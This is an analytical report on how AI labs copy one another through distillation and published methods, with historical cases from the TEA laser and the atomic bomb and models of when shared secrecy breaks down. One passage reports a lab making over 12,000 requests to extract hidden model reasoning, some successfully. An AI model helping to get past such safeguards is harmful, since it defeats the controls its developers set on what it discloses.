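Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (*The Distillation Game*, 2026) measured how much a student model gains when only its training data changes. Their student was Llama-3.2-3B, an open-weight model with three billion parameters, tiny by current standards. They trained it on mathematics problems with only the answers, and then on reasoning written by three commercial models. They tested it on GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, and on MATH, which contains harder competition problems.

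| What the student trained on | Score on GSM8K | Score on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

Training on worked solutions instead of answers alone added 48 to 51 points on GSM8K but only one to five on MATH. Part of the GSM8K gain is probably because the model learns to write out its steps instead of producing the result at once, which makes multi-step arithmetic much easier.

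The strength of the teacher made little difference. In the main experiments, the teacher was an open-weight model with seven billion parameters that solved 87% of GSM8K and 62% of MATH. The student reached about 57% and 15%, roughly the same as when it learned from the commercial models. Its small size therefore seems to have limited it more than the quality of the teacher's outputs did. A student as large as Kimi K3 could presumably learn far more, and a real campaign collects millions of answers, while the experiment used about 5,000 training problems for each test. The experiment shows that a student can learn much more from written reasoning than from answers, but it can't show how many months a frontier-sized follower would save.

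### What hiding the reasoning changes

OpenAI has hidden o1's full reasoning since its release, and Google and Anthropic now also limit how much reasoning customers see. A summary gives the outline of a solution without the false starts and corrections. In experiments by Allouah and colleagues, training on summaries improved student models, but less than training on full reasoning did, and training on answers alone usually helped least. Summarising also doesn't always keep the full reasoning hidden. Anthropic says that one lab made over 12,000 test requests designed to extract it, and that the vast majority failed but some succeeded.

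Hiding the reasoning also protects agents less than it protects models that answer questions. When an agent repairs a program, the customer can see the files it opened, the commands it ran and the mistakes it corrected. This record is a worked solution that a student model can learn from.

A lab can instead alter the answers. One defence that Allouah and colleagues tested chooses each token by mixing the teacher's prediction with that of a small, weak model:

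*p*(*y*) ∝ *p*<sub>teacher</sub>(*y*)<sup>1−γ</sup> × *p*<sub>weak</sub>(*y*)<sup>γ</sup>

The defence mixes the teacher's token probabilities with those of a weak model, and the number γ sets its strength. The mixture suppresses tokens that are likely under the teacher but not under the weak model, because a student would learn most from those. For example, suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the first has an 80% chance under the teacher and a 20% chance under the weak model. With γ = 0.65, the setting reported for GSM8K, the mixture gives that token a 40% chance.

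The defence reduced the student's GSM8K score from about 57% to 39%, but a student that adapted to it recovered to 49%. The teacher's own score fell from 87% to 82%, and its answers took 64% longer to generate. A company that used the defence would be selling every customer a slower and less accurate product to lower an adaptive copier's score by about eight points. Toner (2026) similarly warned in testimony to the US Senate that some measures against distillation could make American companies less competitive or draw resources away from other threats, such as break-ins and insiders.

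### A main cause of catching up, or a head start?

Anthropic says that the rapid progress of the labs it accused depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The three US agencies went further, calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. In September Anthropic said its own research had found "significant uplift" in programming, tool use and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the labs had collected, but it gave no figure. Anthropic competes with these labs and campaigns for tighter controls on chip exports, and it cites distillation to argue that Chinese progress doesn't prove the controls have failed.

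Lambert disagrees about the size of the effect. He accepts that distillation can bring massive gains in a skill that a lab has no process of its own for training, but he doesn't consider it crucial to what Chinese labs achieve in post-training. Like Anthropic, he has a stake in the question, since he has used other models' outputs in his work on Olmo 3. He gives three main reasons for his view.

The first is volume. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. For Moonshot and MiniMax together, he estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is substantial compared with the roughly 20 billion tokens of example answers used to fine-tune Olmo 3. But he was writing in February. On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens, or 10–24% as many as Moonshot used to pretrain Kimi K2. DeepSeek's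 exchange count for two weeks in July was 80 times its February total. Neither Alibaba's volume nor DeepSeek's is now negligible, even if only a small part of this text went into training.

His second reason is that the outputs are hard to use well. Researchers have often found that training on a particular teacher model's outputs unexpectedly makes the student model worse, so a lab needs skill and many experiments to benefit.

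The third is that reinforcement learning has to train the student model on its own attempts, so another model's answers can't replace them. Generating these attempts takes most of the compute used in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning without any examples of reasoning. On this view, distillation supplies starting data, and most of the remaining improvement comes from reinforcement learning.

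Starting data can still matter a great deal, because a student model learns nothing from a problem that it fails on every attempt. Suppose, as a made-up example, that training on a few thousand copied solutions raised the student's chance of solving each of its hardest problems from 0.1% to 5% per attempt. With 16 attempts at each problem, its chance of at least one success would rise from 1.6% to 56%, so it could learn from about 35 times as many of those problems in each round. A lab without a teacher model to copy could pay experts to write the solutions, or save the student's rare successes and train on those. Both methods work, but they require more money or compute.

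Lambert concluded that unauthorised distillation had contributed to Kimi K3 "at most to a relatively small degree", and comparing the labs gives him some support. By Anthropic's counts for the summer, Alibaba copied far more than Moonshot or Z.ai, but it came eighth, behind both, in the July ranking by Interconnects. MiniMax, the heaviest copier in February, was not in the top eight. The comparison is weak, however, because Anthropic can count only the traffic it detects on its own models, and the labs could also copy from OpenAI and Google.

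The founder of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reportedly forbade researchers to distil rival models (train on their outputs) and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). If the report is right, the company's leadership expected distillation to save time. ByteDance is the nearest thing to a control group, but comparing it with its rivals can't show how much time distillation saves, because it also differs from them in money, staff and products. A writer for the blog Interconnected visited most of the leading Chinese labs and found that only some of them distil American models.

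No reliable estimate has appeared since these accusations began. Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that the benefit is hard to measure from outside. In October, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) still described the effectiveness and cost of distillation as unresolved. Epoch AI guesses that distillation might reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold. If the saving is threefold, losing it would set a follower back roughly six to ten months, the same as lacking a secret method that triples compute efficiency. That is as long as the whole measured lag. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because the follower could get starting data elsewhere.

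Other open-weight models are one of those sources, and nobody can cut off access to them once their weights are public. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American start-up Thinking Machines used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. If Kimi K2.5 had picked up skills from Claude, Inkling could have acquired some of them without Thinking Machines opening an account with Anthropic.

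## If a method were published, how soon could others use it?

A capable AI lab can probably get a published training method working in a few weeks to two months if it can add the method to a model it already has. A new architecture takes longer to spread because the lab has to wait for its next large training run. Papers leave out much of the know-how a method requires, so other labs need time to catch up even after a method is published. The more time they need, the less a lab gains by withholding the paper. AI agents could shorten that time by rebuilding methods from papers, but in tests published in 2026 they still failed to rebuild most methods.

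### How absorption time changes the secrecy delay

The earlier formula for the secrecy delay assumed that a follower could use a published method at once. If the follower instead needs an absorption time *a* to get the method working, the formula becomes

secrecy delay = max(*m*, *c*) − max(*a*, *c*)

As before, *c* is the time to assemble chips and data, and *m* is the time to find the method unaided, which now includes getting it working. In the table, *m* is six months, the made-up figure from the earlier example.

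| Absorption time (*a*) | Secrecy delay if the follower already has its chips | Secrecy delay if chips take 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 2 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 5 months | 1 month | 1 month |

An absorption time of three months halves the secrecy delay for a follower that already has its chips. It makes no difference to a follower that must wait four months for chips, because its engineers can finish the work during the wait.

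### The laser that nobody could build from papers

Other developers need time to absorb a published method mainly because of tacit knowledge, which includes skills nobody can put into words and details nobody has bothered or chosen to write down.

The classic study, *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), concerns the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one early in 1968, but the device remained classified for two years. In the summer of 1971 Collins, a sociologist, found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and someone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from people who already had a working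 laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff moves.

The written accounts failed partly because scientists withheld information. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that its articles always proved it had succeeded but never enabled anyone else to do the same. Some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors didn't learn about anything they hadn't thought to ask.

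The builders also didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining. Another laboratory couldn't machine them that precisely and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. A British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

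Classification seems to have given the Canadians a lead of less than two years. A British defence laboratory and a French one built a more advanced version no more than six months after the Canadians did, though neither had thought of the simpler design.

More delicate skills can take much longer to spread. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes Russian measurements of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating. Western groups took about 20 years to repeat them, partly because they lacked tacit knowledge. One difficulty was holding the crystal without absorbing its energy.

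### Copying the atomic bomb

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi extended the argument to nuclear weapons, in a study that is also a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. They interviewed weapons designers, one of whom had tried to write a classified textbook on the subject and found it impossible. They also compared how long each country took to build its first bomb.

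| Country | What its designers could work from | Start of work to first test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Existing nuclear physics | 1942 to 1945 |
| Soviet Union | A detailed diagram and description from the spy Klaus Fuchs | 1945 to 1949 |
| Britain | More than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos, the American design laboratory | 1947 to 1952 |
| France | No known design to copy | 1955 to 1960 |
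| China | Shredded but legible Soviet notes on part of the design | About 1955 to 1964 |

The Soviet and British teams set out to copy the American plutonium bomb, and both took longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Most of their difficulties were practical. For example, the British couldn't stop the explosive charges from shrinking unevenly as they set, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

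These intervals don't measure the effect of tacit knowledge alone. Each country had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium as well as design a weapon, and MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that nobody can tell how long the design would have taken by itself. The time needed to get chips causes the same difficulty in AI. Unlike the Americans, the followers also had the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work.

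The main reply is that technical skill has become a much weaker barrier. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that even developing countries may now have enough skill. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries had acquired gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, with "a minimum of technical and human resources". He attributes this to countries' abilities growing while the technology stood still. However, centrifuges make the material for a bomb, so this evidence doesn't directly contradict what MacKenzie and Spinardi say about designing the bomb itself.

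The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) describes an American test of the design step. A government laboratory hired physicists who had just finished their doctorates and knew little about nuclear physics. Using only public sources, two of them completed a design for a plutonium bomb in 1967, after three years. They were confident that it would work, but the laboratory's reviewers were not, and nobody built it. The experiment shows how far a beginner can get in designing a bomb from written sources, while MacKenzie and Spinardi's strongest evidence is about turning a design into a working object.

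Dennis argues in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower and more expensive but rarely stops it. He also points out that know-how can be built into equipment. PCR, a way of copying DNA, once depended on a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, but now laboratories buy a machine for it. AI developers benefit similarly from public training software, which Meta used when it copied GPT-3.

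How long a missing detail delays a follower depends on how much the follower already knows. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes Iranian centrifuges that broke apart because technicians had assembled them with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat that unbalanced the rotors. The engineers worked this out themselves and probably lost only weeks. Four countries went from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb after the United States did, and three of them took less time than the Americans had. A lab that already trains large models is in a similar position when a rival publishes a new method, because it has to learn a few new skills instead of building a whole industry.

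### What AI papers leave out

A typical paper on a training method omits several things that a follower needs:

- **Data mixture.** The paper may name the sources but not their proportions or the rules for cleaning them. The students who copied GPT-2 had to guess at these rules.
- **Failed runs.** Authors mostly describe the design that worked, so readers may repeat experiments that the lab has already abandoned.
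- **Settings that work only at scale.** A learning rate that suits a small model can make the training of a large one collapse.
- **Infrastructure.** A large run needs software that divides the work among thousands of chips and restarts it after a fault.
- **Reward design.** In reinforcement learning, the result can depend on small choices, such as whether a correct answer that is too long still earns the reward.

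Engineers could write most of this down, and a lab that wanted to help others could publish it. It is harder to write down the judgement an experienced engineer uses to notice, a few hours into a run, that something is going wrong.

In 2019 the computer scientist Edward Raff reported that he had tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers from 1984 to 2017 without using their authors' code, and had succeeded with 63.5% of them. Contact with the authors made a large difference, as it had with the TEA laser. When he wrote to authors with questions, he reproduced 85% of the papers whose authors replied and 4% of those whose authors didn't. Part of this gap may exist because authors are more willing to answer when their papers are sound. Most of the papers also predate large language models, so the success rate is a poor guide to current methods.

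### Rebuilding DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published the method and weights of its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, but not the training code or data. Within days, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, began a public project called Open-R1 to supply the missing parts. Its engineers noted that outsiders also didn't know which settings worked best for models of different kinds and sizes.

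The basic effect was easy to reproduce. Four days after the release, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, reported that a small model had learned to check its own work in a number game, at a cost of less than $30 in computing time.

Matching DeepSeek's results on a larger model took about eight weeks. DeepSeek had reported that its reinforcement learning brought an open-weight model of 32 billion parameters to 47% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. In March, researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University reported that the same model reached only 30% when they first applied DeepSeek's published algorithm. They then made four changes, including leaving out questions that the model always or never solved and changing the penalty for overlong answers. The score rose to 50%, with half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used.

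This team probably needed less than eight weeks to absorb the method, because that time also included writing a paper and going beyond DeepSeek's result. But their model had only about a twentieth of R1's parameters, and infrastructure gets harder to build as models grow. The team also had the resources of a large technology company. Their timing is broadly in line with Cottier's estimates of two weeks to two months for GPT-3's missing training code.

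### From a published idea to a frontier model: Gated Delta Networks

A change of architecture can take much longer to reach leading models. In a standard transformer, the attention mechanism compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the cost rises steeply with the length of the text. A Gated Delta Network instead keeps a memory of fixed size, a grid of numbers *S* that it updates at each token:

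S<sub>t</sub> = α<sub>t</sub> S<sub>t−1</sub> (I − β<sub>t</sub> k<sub>t</sub> k<sub>t</sub><sup>T</sup>) + β<sub>t</sub> v<sub>t</sub> k<sub>t</sub><sup>T</sup>

Here *v<sub>t</sub>* is the information to store, *k<sub>t</sub>* is the key that the model stores it under, and I is the identity matrix. The model sets α<sub>t</sub> and β<sub>t</sub>, which lie between 0 and 1. A lower α makes everything in the memory fade faster, and β controls how far the new information replaces whatever was stored under the same key. If the key has length 1, looking it up straight after the update gives

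α<sub>t</sub>(1 − β<sub>t</sub>) × (old value) + β<sub>t</sub> × (new value).

With β = 1, the new value replaces the old one. With β = 0.5 and no fading (α = 1), the result is an even mixture of the two.

Researchers introduced the design in late 2024. Alibaba used it in September 2025 in Qwen3-Next, a model with 80 billion parameters. A month later, Moonshot described its own variant in a paper on its Kimi Linear model, and in July 2026 it announced Kimi K3, which uses that variant and has 2.8 trillion parameters. Interconnects notes that the latest Qwen models also use a related architecture, and considers this a quick move from academic research to frontier-scale models. The move took about a year and a half, and the original idea was not kept secret.

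Learning to implement the method probably took up only a small part of that time. The update rule fits on one line, and a capable team could presumably have had a small model running within weeks. Doubt about whether the method would work in large models better explains most of the first nine months. Researchers have proposed many replacements for standard attention, and a lab can find out which still work in large models only by testing them at increasing sizes.

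Labs then had to wait for a suitable training run. A developer chooses an architecture before pretraining and can't easily change it afterwards. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, probably too soon after the Gated Delta Networks paper to use its method, and its next generation came a year later. The dates don't show exactly how much of the delay came from doubt and how much from waiting, but better instructions in the paper wouldn't have shortened either by much.

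A frontier lab's published method would probably spread faster than this academic idea did. If the lab has already used the method in a leading model, followers know that it works at scale and can skip much of the testing. o1 and R1 had already shown that reasoning training worked, which may be one reason R1's method spread in weeks. Labs could also add it to base models they already had. Withholding a method therefore delays followers both by denying them instructions and by leaving them unsure whether the method is worth the cost of a large run.

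### Can AI agents rebuild a method from its paper?

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 20 machine-learning papers from a 2024 conference. An agent had to write all the code, run the experiments and match the results without looking at the authors' code. The team divided the papers into 8,316 small requirements and weighted them by importance. Agents got partial credit, so a score of 21% doesn't mean that an agent fully replicated a fifth of the papers.

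For comparison, people with or studying for machine learning PhDs attempted some of the same papers and were allowed to use AI assistants. Three people attempted each paper, and only the best attempt counted. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports newer results, including those of a system called AiScientist.

| Who did the work | Papers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
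| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2025 | 20 | 21.0% |
| OpenAI's o1, prompted to keep working, 2025 | 20 | 24.4% |
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, 2026 | 20 | 29.5% |
| AiScientist, 2026 | 20 | 33.7% |
| OpenAI's o1, 2025 | 3 | 26.6% |
| Human researchers, 48 hours of work, 2025 | 3 | 41.4% |

Even trained researchers can need more than two days to reproduce a published method. The best of three earned less than half the credit after 48 hours. The o1 agent was ahead of the researchers at first because it wrote a lot of code quickly, but it made little progress after the first hour and fell behind after a day. It scored 43.4% when Starace and colleagues graded only whether its code looked correct, much higher than its score for the whole task. Writing code for a method is evidently easier than getting that code to produce the right results.

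LLM Stats' *PaperBench* page lists a much higher score, 63.5%, for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The page doesn't specify the version of the test, but the score is probably from the easier version, which grades only the code.

PaperBench makes replication easier than it would be in practice, because each agent also received clarifications from the paper's authors, the kind of help that laser builders got by telephone. Newer models' training data may also have included the authors' code. On the other hand, the 2026 scores come from the spring, before models such as GPT-6 Astra were available.

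*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) ran four agents once each on 100 newer papers, from a conference held in late 2025, and fixed in advance which result the agents had to reproduce. The best agent in each group reproduced 41% of the papers with code, data and trained weights available, 27% of those without weights, and 15% of those without code. The groups contain different papers, so the lack of code may not explain the whole drop. The most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 runs, was to write out the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Better working habits could correct this without any new information from the papers' authors.

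Both tests use conference papers, whose experiments need far less computing power than training a frontier model. The tests show that agents can already do part of the work of adopting a method, but not how well agents would handle a training run on thousands of chips.

### Why better agents could make secrecy matter more

Tacit knowledge slows the spread of a method even when its developer publishes everything it can. If agents reduce that barrier, publication will help followers sooner, and withholding the paper will delay them longer. In the first example, a follower with its chips ready needed six months to find a method on its own and three to absorb it from a paper.

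| Effect of AI agents (invented figures) | Finding the method unaided | Absorbing it from a paper | Secrecy delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 6 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Agents speed up absorption only | 6 months | 1 month | 5 months |
| Agents speed up both | 3 months | 1 month | 2 months |

In the second row, the secrecy delay grows even though the follower without the paper is no slower than before. In the third row, agents also speed up rediscovery, and secrecy helps the leader less than it did without agents. Agents will probably get good at rebuilding methods first, because a paper describes what to build and includes numbers they can check their work against. If so, withholding papers will matter more at first, then less as agents learn to find the methods themselves.

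Help from AI agents would make the most difference to developers that have chips but few experienced engineers. Today these developers may need many months to start using a published frontier method, while a rival frontier lab needs only weeks. Frontier labs could limit how much their own agents help with this work, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but a developer could use an open-weight agent instead.

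## What happens when one lab publishes what others withhold?

When several labs know the same method, it stays secret only until one of them publishes it. In AI, the lab that publishes is often a Chinese company, such as DeepSeek, that is a few months behind the leaders. It can publish only what it has already found, so the leaders can still keep a method secret until then, but this limits how long other developers go without it. Physicists faced a similar problem in 1939, when a group in Paris refused to join an American plan to keep research on nuclear fission secret. A second attempt succeeded in 1940, though historians disagree about how much it hindered Germany.

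### The weakest link

A public good benefits everyone in a group, whether or not they helped provide it. Economists usually assume that the amount available is the sum of what people contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described cases in which the amount available is the smallest single contribution. For example, if each person is responsible for one link of a chain, the chain is only as strong as its weakest link.

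Shared secrecy follows this weakest-link rule. If lab *i* finds a method in month *f<sub>i</sub>* and publishes it *h<sub>i</sub>* months later, the method becomes public in month

min(*f*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>1</sub>, …, *f<sub>n</sub>* + *h<sub>n</sub>*).

Nine labs that would stay silent for ten years make no difference if the tenth publishes next month.

Hirshleifer found that people come closer to providing enough of a public good under this rule than under the usual one, which adds up everyone's contributions, because nobody can rely on others to make up for their own neglect. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed experimentally that people free-ride least in such cases. Shared secrecy would therefore be fairly robust if every lab wanted it, but a lab that trails the leaders may gain more from publishing.

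The group that must stay silent to keep a secret can also grow. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and none of them revealed it. Then the staff of an American magazine, *The Progressive*, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

### The unilateralist's curse

That example comes from Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They show that secrecy can end too soon even if everyone involved wants only what is best for the world. Suppose that publishing a method would have a value of *V* to the world, and that *V* is negative. Each of *N* labs estimates *V* with some random error and publishes if its estimate is above zero. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is smaller than *x*, each lab stays silent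 with probability *F*(−*V*), and the chance that at least one publishes is

*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

The lab most optimistic about publishing decides for everyone, and having more labs makes it more likely that one is much too optimistic. If the labs' errors in estimating the harm are independent and follow a bell curve whose standard deviation equals the true harm, a single lab wrongly publishes 16% of the time. The chance that at least one lab does so is 50% with four labs and 82% with ten. If each lab has only a 10% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one of ten publishes is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 65%.

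Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that a lab in this position should ask how much to trust its estimate if all the others have decided against publishing. In their example, where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, each of two agents should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate is above 1. The labs could also share their reasoning, take a vote or defer to an institution. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that acting alone has often done good, as when Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* bases an objection to the whole argument on that concession.

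The 65% figure also depends on the ten labs deciding independently, which real labs don't do. In each row of the table, the labs' average chance of publishing is 10%.

| How ten labs decide (invented figures) | Chance that at least one publishes |
|---|---|
| Independently, with a 10% chance each | 65% |
| Independently, but one has a 91% chance and the other nine have 1% each | 92% |
| A government silences all ten half the time; otherwise each has a 20% chance | 45% |
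| All ten follow a single decision | 10% |

A government can encourage or forbid publication by all the labs in its country at once, which makes their decisions more alike. But some labs publish as a matter of strategy and others almost never do, which makes early publication more likely than the average attitude suggests. Labs also react to each other, because once one has published, the rest have little left to protect. The plans of the one or two labs keenest to publish are therefore a better guide to how long a secret will last than the average attitude of all ten.

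### Szilard's plan fails, 1939

When a neutron hits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split, a process called fission. If each fission releases more than one neutron, those neutrons can split more nuclei in a chain reaction, the basis of nuclear power and the atomic bomb. At the start of 1939, physicists knew about fission but not whether it released neutrons.

Weart's *Scientists with a secret* uses interviews and the physicists' papers to reconstruct what followed. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had worried about chain reactions since 1933, and in 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only among themselves. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York, replied "Nuts!" when Szilard asked him in January 1939 to keep work on fission secret.

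On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. In his recollections, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard says he told Joliot that nobody should publish if fission released neutrons. According to Weart, the letter was more tentative. Szilard wrote that physicists might need to prevent publication and that he would send a cable if they agreed to. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later and didn't mention secrecy. No cable arrived for eight weeks, and in mid-March Joliot's group reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

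The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They had sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, then asked the journal to delay publication. When news of the French paper arrived, Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. He also argued that Joliot would eventually have to withhold his results too, because the Americans could read his work while he couldn't read theirs.

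On 31 March Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf finally cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists, a group in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review* agreed to support the plan. Niels Bohr doubted it would work but went along with it.

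Joliot's group refused for several reasons. Joliot believed in open science, and he and his colleagues thought private manuscripts would reach Germany anyway. They also doubted everyone would keep to a pact whose only visible supporters were two refugees. If somebody else published first, the group might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. An inaccurate American press release had also led them to think that the Washington group had already announced their result. The US government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, also attributes the refusal to an early American publication.

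On 7 April the French group sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), and the journal printed it on 22 April. The Columbia group then gave up on secrecy and published too.

### The embargo of 1940

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939, but those in the United States and the Soviet Union continued. Szilard withheld one of his papers in February 1940, then persuaded other physicists, one at a time, to do the same.

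In the spring, Fermi and a student measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. The result suggested that graphite could serve as the moderator a reactor needs, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, eventually persuaded him to withhold it. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. That element, plutonium, was later used in the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki.

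On 15 June the *Physical Review* nevertheless printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had made neptunium, the first step towards plutonium. They hadn't noticed that their work was relevant to chain reactions. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who was asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within a few weeks, Breit's committee controlled what American journals published on the subject. According to APS News (2024), the papers that the *Physical Review* held back included two on plutonium that Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues submitted in early 1941. Both appeared after the war.

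Several things had changed since Szilard's first attempt. Breit promised to publish the papers eventually with their original dates, so authors who waited would still get the credit. His plan also required only American editors and scientists to agree, because the countries at war were already withholding their own work. German troops were also pursuing the remains of the French army. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. This fits Hirshleifer's argument that people become unusually unselfish in a disaster, when the group's survival may depend on each person doing their part.

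### What secrecy did to German and Soviet work

Historians broadly agree that the French paper of April 1939 prompted German scientists to act. Physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg wrote to the authorities about chain reactions, and on 29 April a group of scientists met in Berlin to found what became known as the Uranium Club. But Plokhy writes in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* that the project had little government support until the army took it over in September.

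The effect of the 1940 embargo is much less certain. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons to be useful as a moderator. Germany chose heavy water instead and never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure for carbon might have changed the course of the war, because the Germans would have learned that Bothe's result was wrong.

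Park, Herzele and Koeth disagree in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024). They calculate that Bothe was right about his graphite, which contained more boron than any that Fermi tested. Boron strongly absorbs neutrons. Another German physicist detected the boron within months. In February 1942 an army report acknowledged the boron but judged that making purer carbon was practically impossible. The Americans succeeded because they found an exceptionally pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. Germany's imports of American coke had ended in January 1940, before Fermi measured carbon. If Park and colleagues are right, publishing Fermi's figure would not have given Germany a graphite reactor.

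Withholding Turner's paper probably didn't delay Germany for long either, since Plokhy credits the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker with having the same idea in 1940. The historian Mark Walker considers the German and American projects comparable until the summer of 1942, two years after the embargo took hold. After that, the United States invested heavily in factories and a weapons laboratory, while the war made research in Germany increasingly difficult. So a lack of resources seems to have held Germany back more than a lack of American papers did.

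The French results may have prompted Soviet physicists to write to the Academy of Sciences in 1939, though Weart is unsure. Plokhy dates the start of the Soviet project to May 1940, when a historian at Yale read about uranium on the front page of the *New York Times* and mailed the article to his father, a leading Soviet scientist. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* that two Soviet physicists also used a paper Rudolf Peierls had published in Britain to calculate that a bomb might need only 10 kilograms of material.

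The embargo itself later gave the Soviet Union a clue. Georgii Flerov, a young physicist, noticed that American journals had stopped printing new work on nuclear physics, concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942. According to a review of Holloway's history in The New York Review of Books, the letter was probably not decisive, because Soviet spies had already obtained a British report that a bomb was feasible. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942 and made it a crash programme only after Hiroshima.

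### Which AI labs publish their methods

AI has no equivalent of Breit's committee. Labs post papers on their own websites, and the developers who would have to agree to an embargo work in rival countries. Many of those developers disclose a good deal more than their models' weights.

| Developer | Examples of what it has published beyond weights |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | The algorithm, rewards and training stages of R1; the architecture and training system of V3 |
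| Moonshot | Its way of generating training data for agents; the two main new architectural components of Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | The architecture of Qwen3-Next |
| Z.ai | The design of slime, its system for running reinforcement learning |
| Nvidia | A method for cutting down large models; hybrid architectures and some of the training data for its Nemotron models |
| Ai2, an American non-profit | Data, code and intermediate checkpoints for every stage of Olmo 3 |

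The labs that disclose the most are not the closest to the frontier. Another developer could rebuild Olmo 3 from what Ai2 has released, but the model is small and far less capable than the leading ones. DeepSeek and Moonshot are much closer to the leaders, and they describe their algorithms and architectures in detail but withhold most of their data. Other developers can therefore get full instructions for reaching an older level of capability, but only partial instructions for a recent one.

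Chinese rivals have made heavy use of DeepSeek's papers. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 describes an architecture similar to DeepSeek V3's, and the team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that improved on R1's training started from DeepSeek's published algorithm. In early 2026, people in the industry told the newsletter AI Proem that Kimi K2.5 and Z.ai's GLM-5 were both built on DeepSeek's releases (*The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*). One person described colleagues who felt they could gain less from months of their own experiments than from waiting for DeepSeek's next model.

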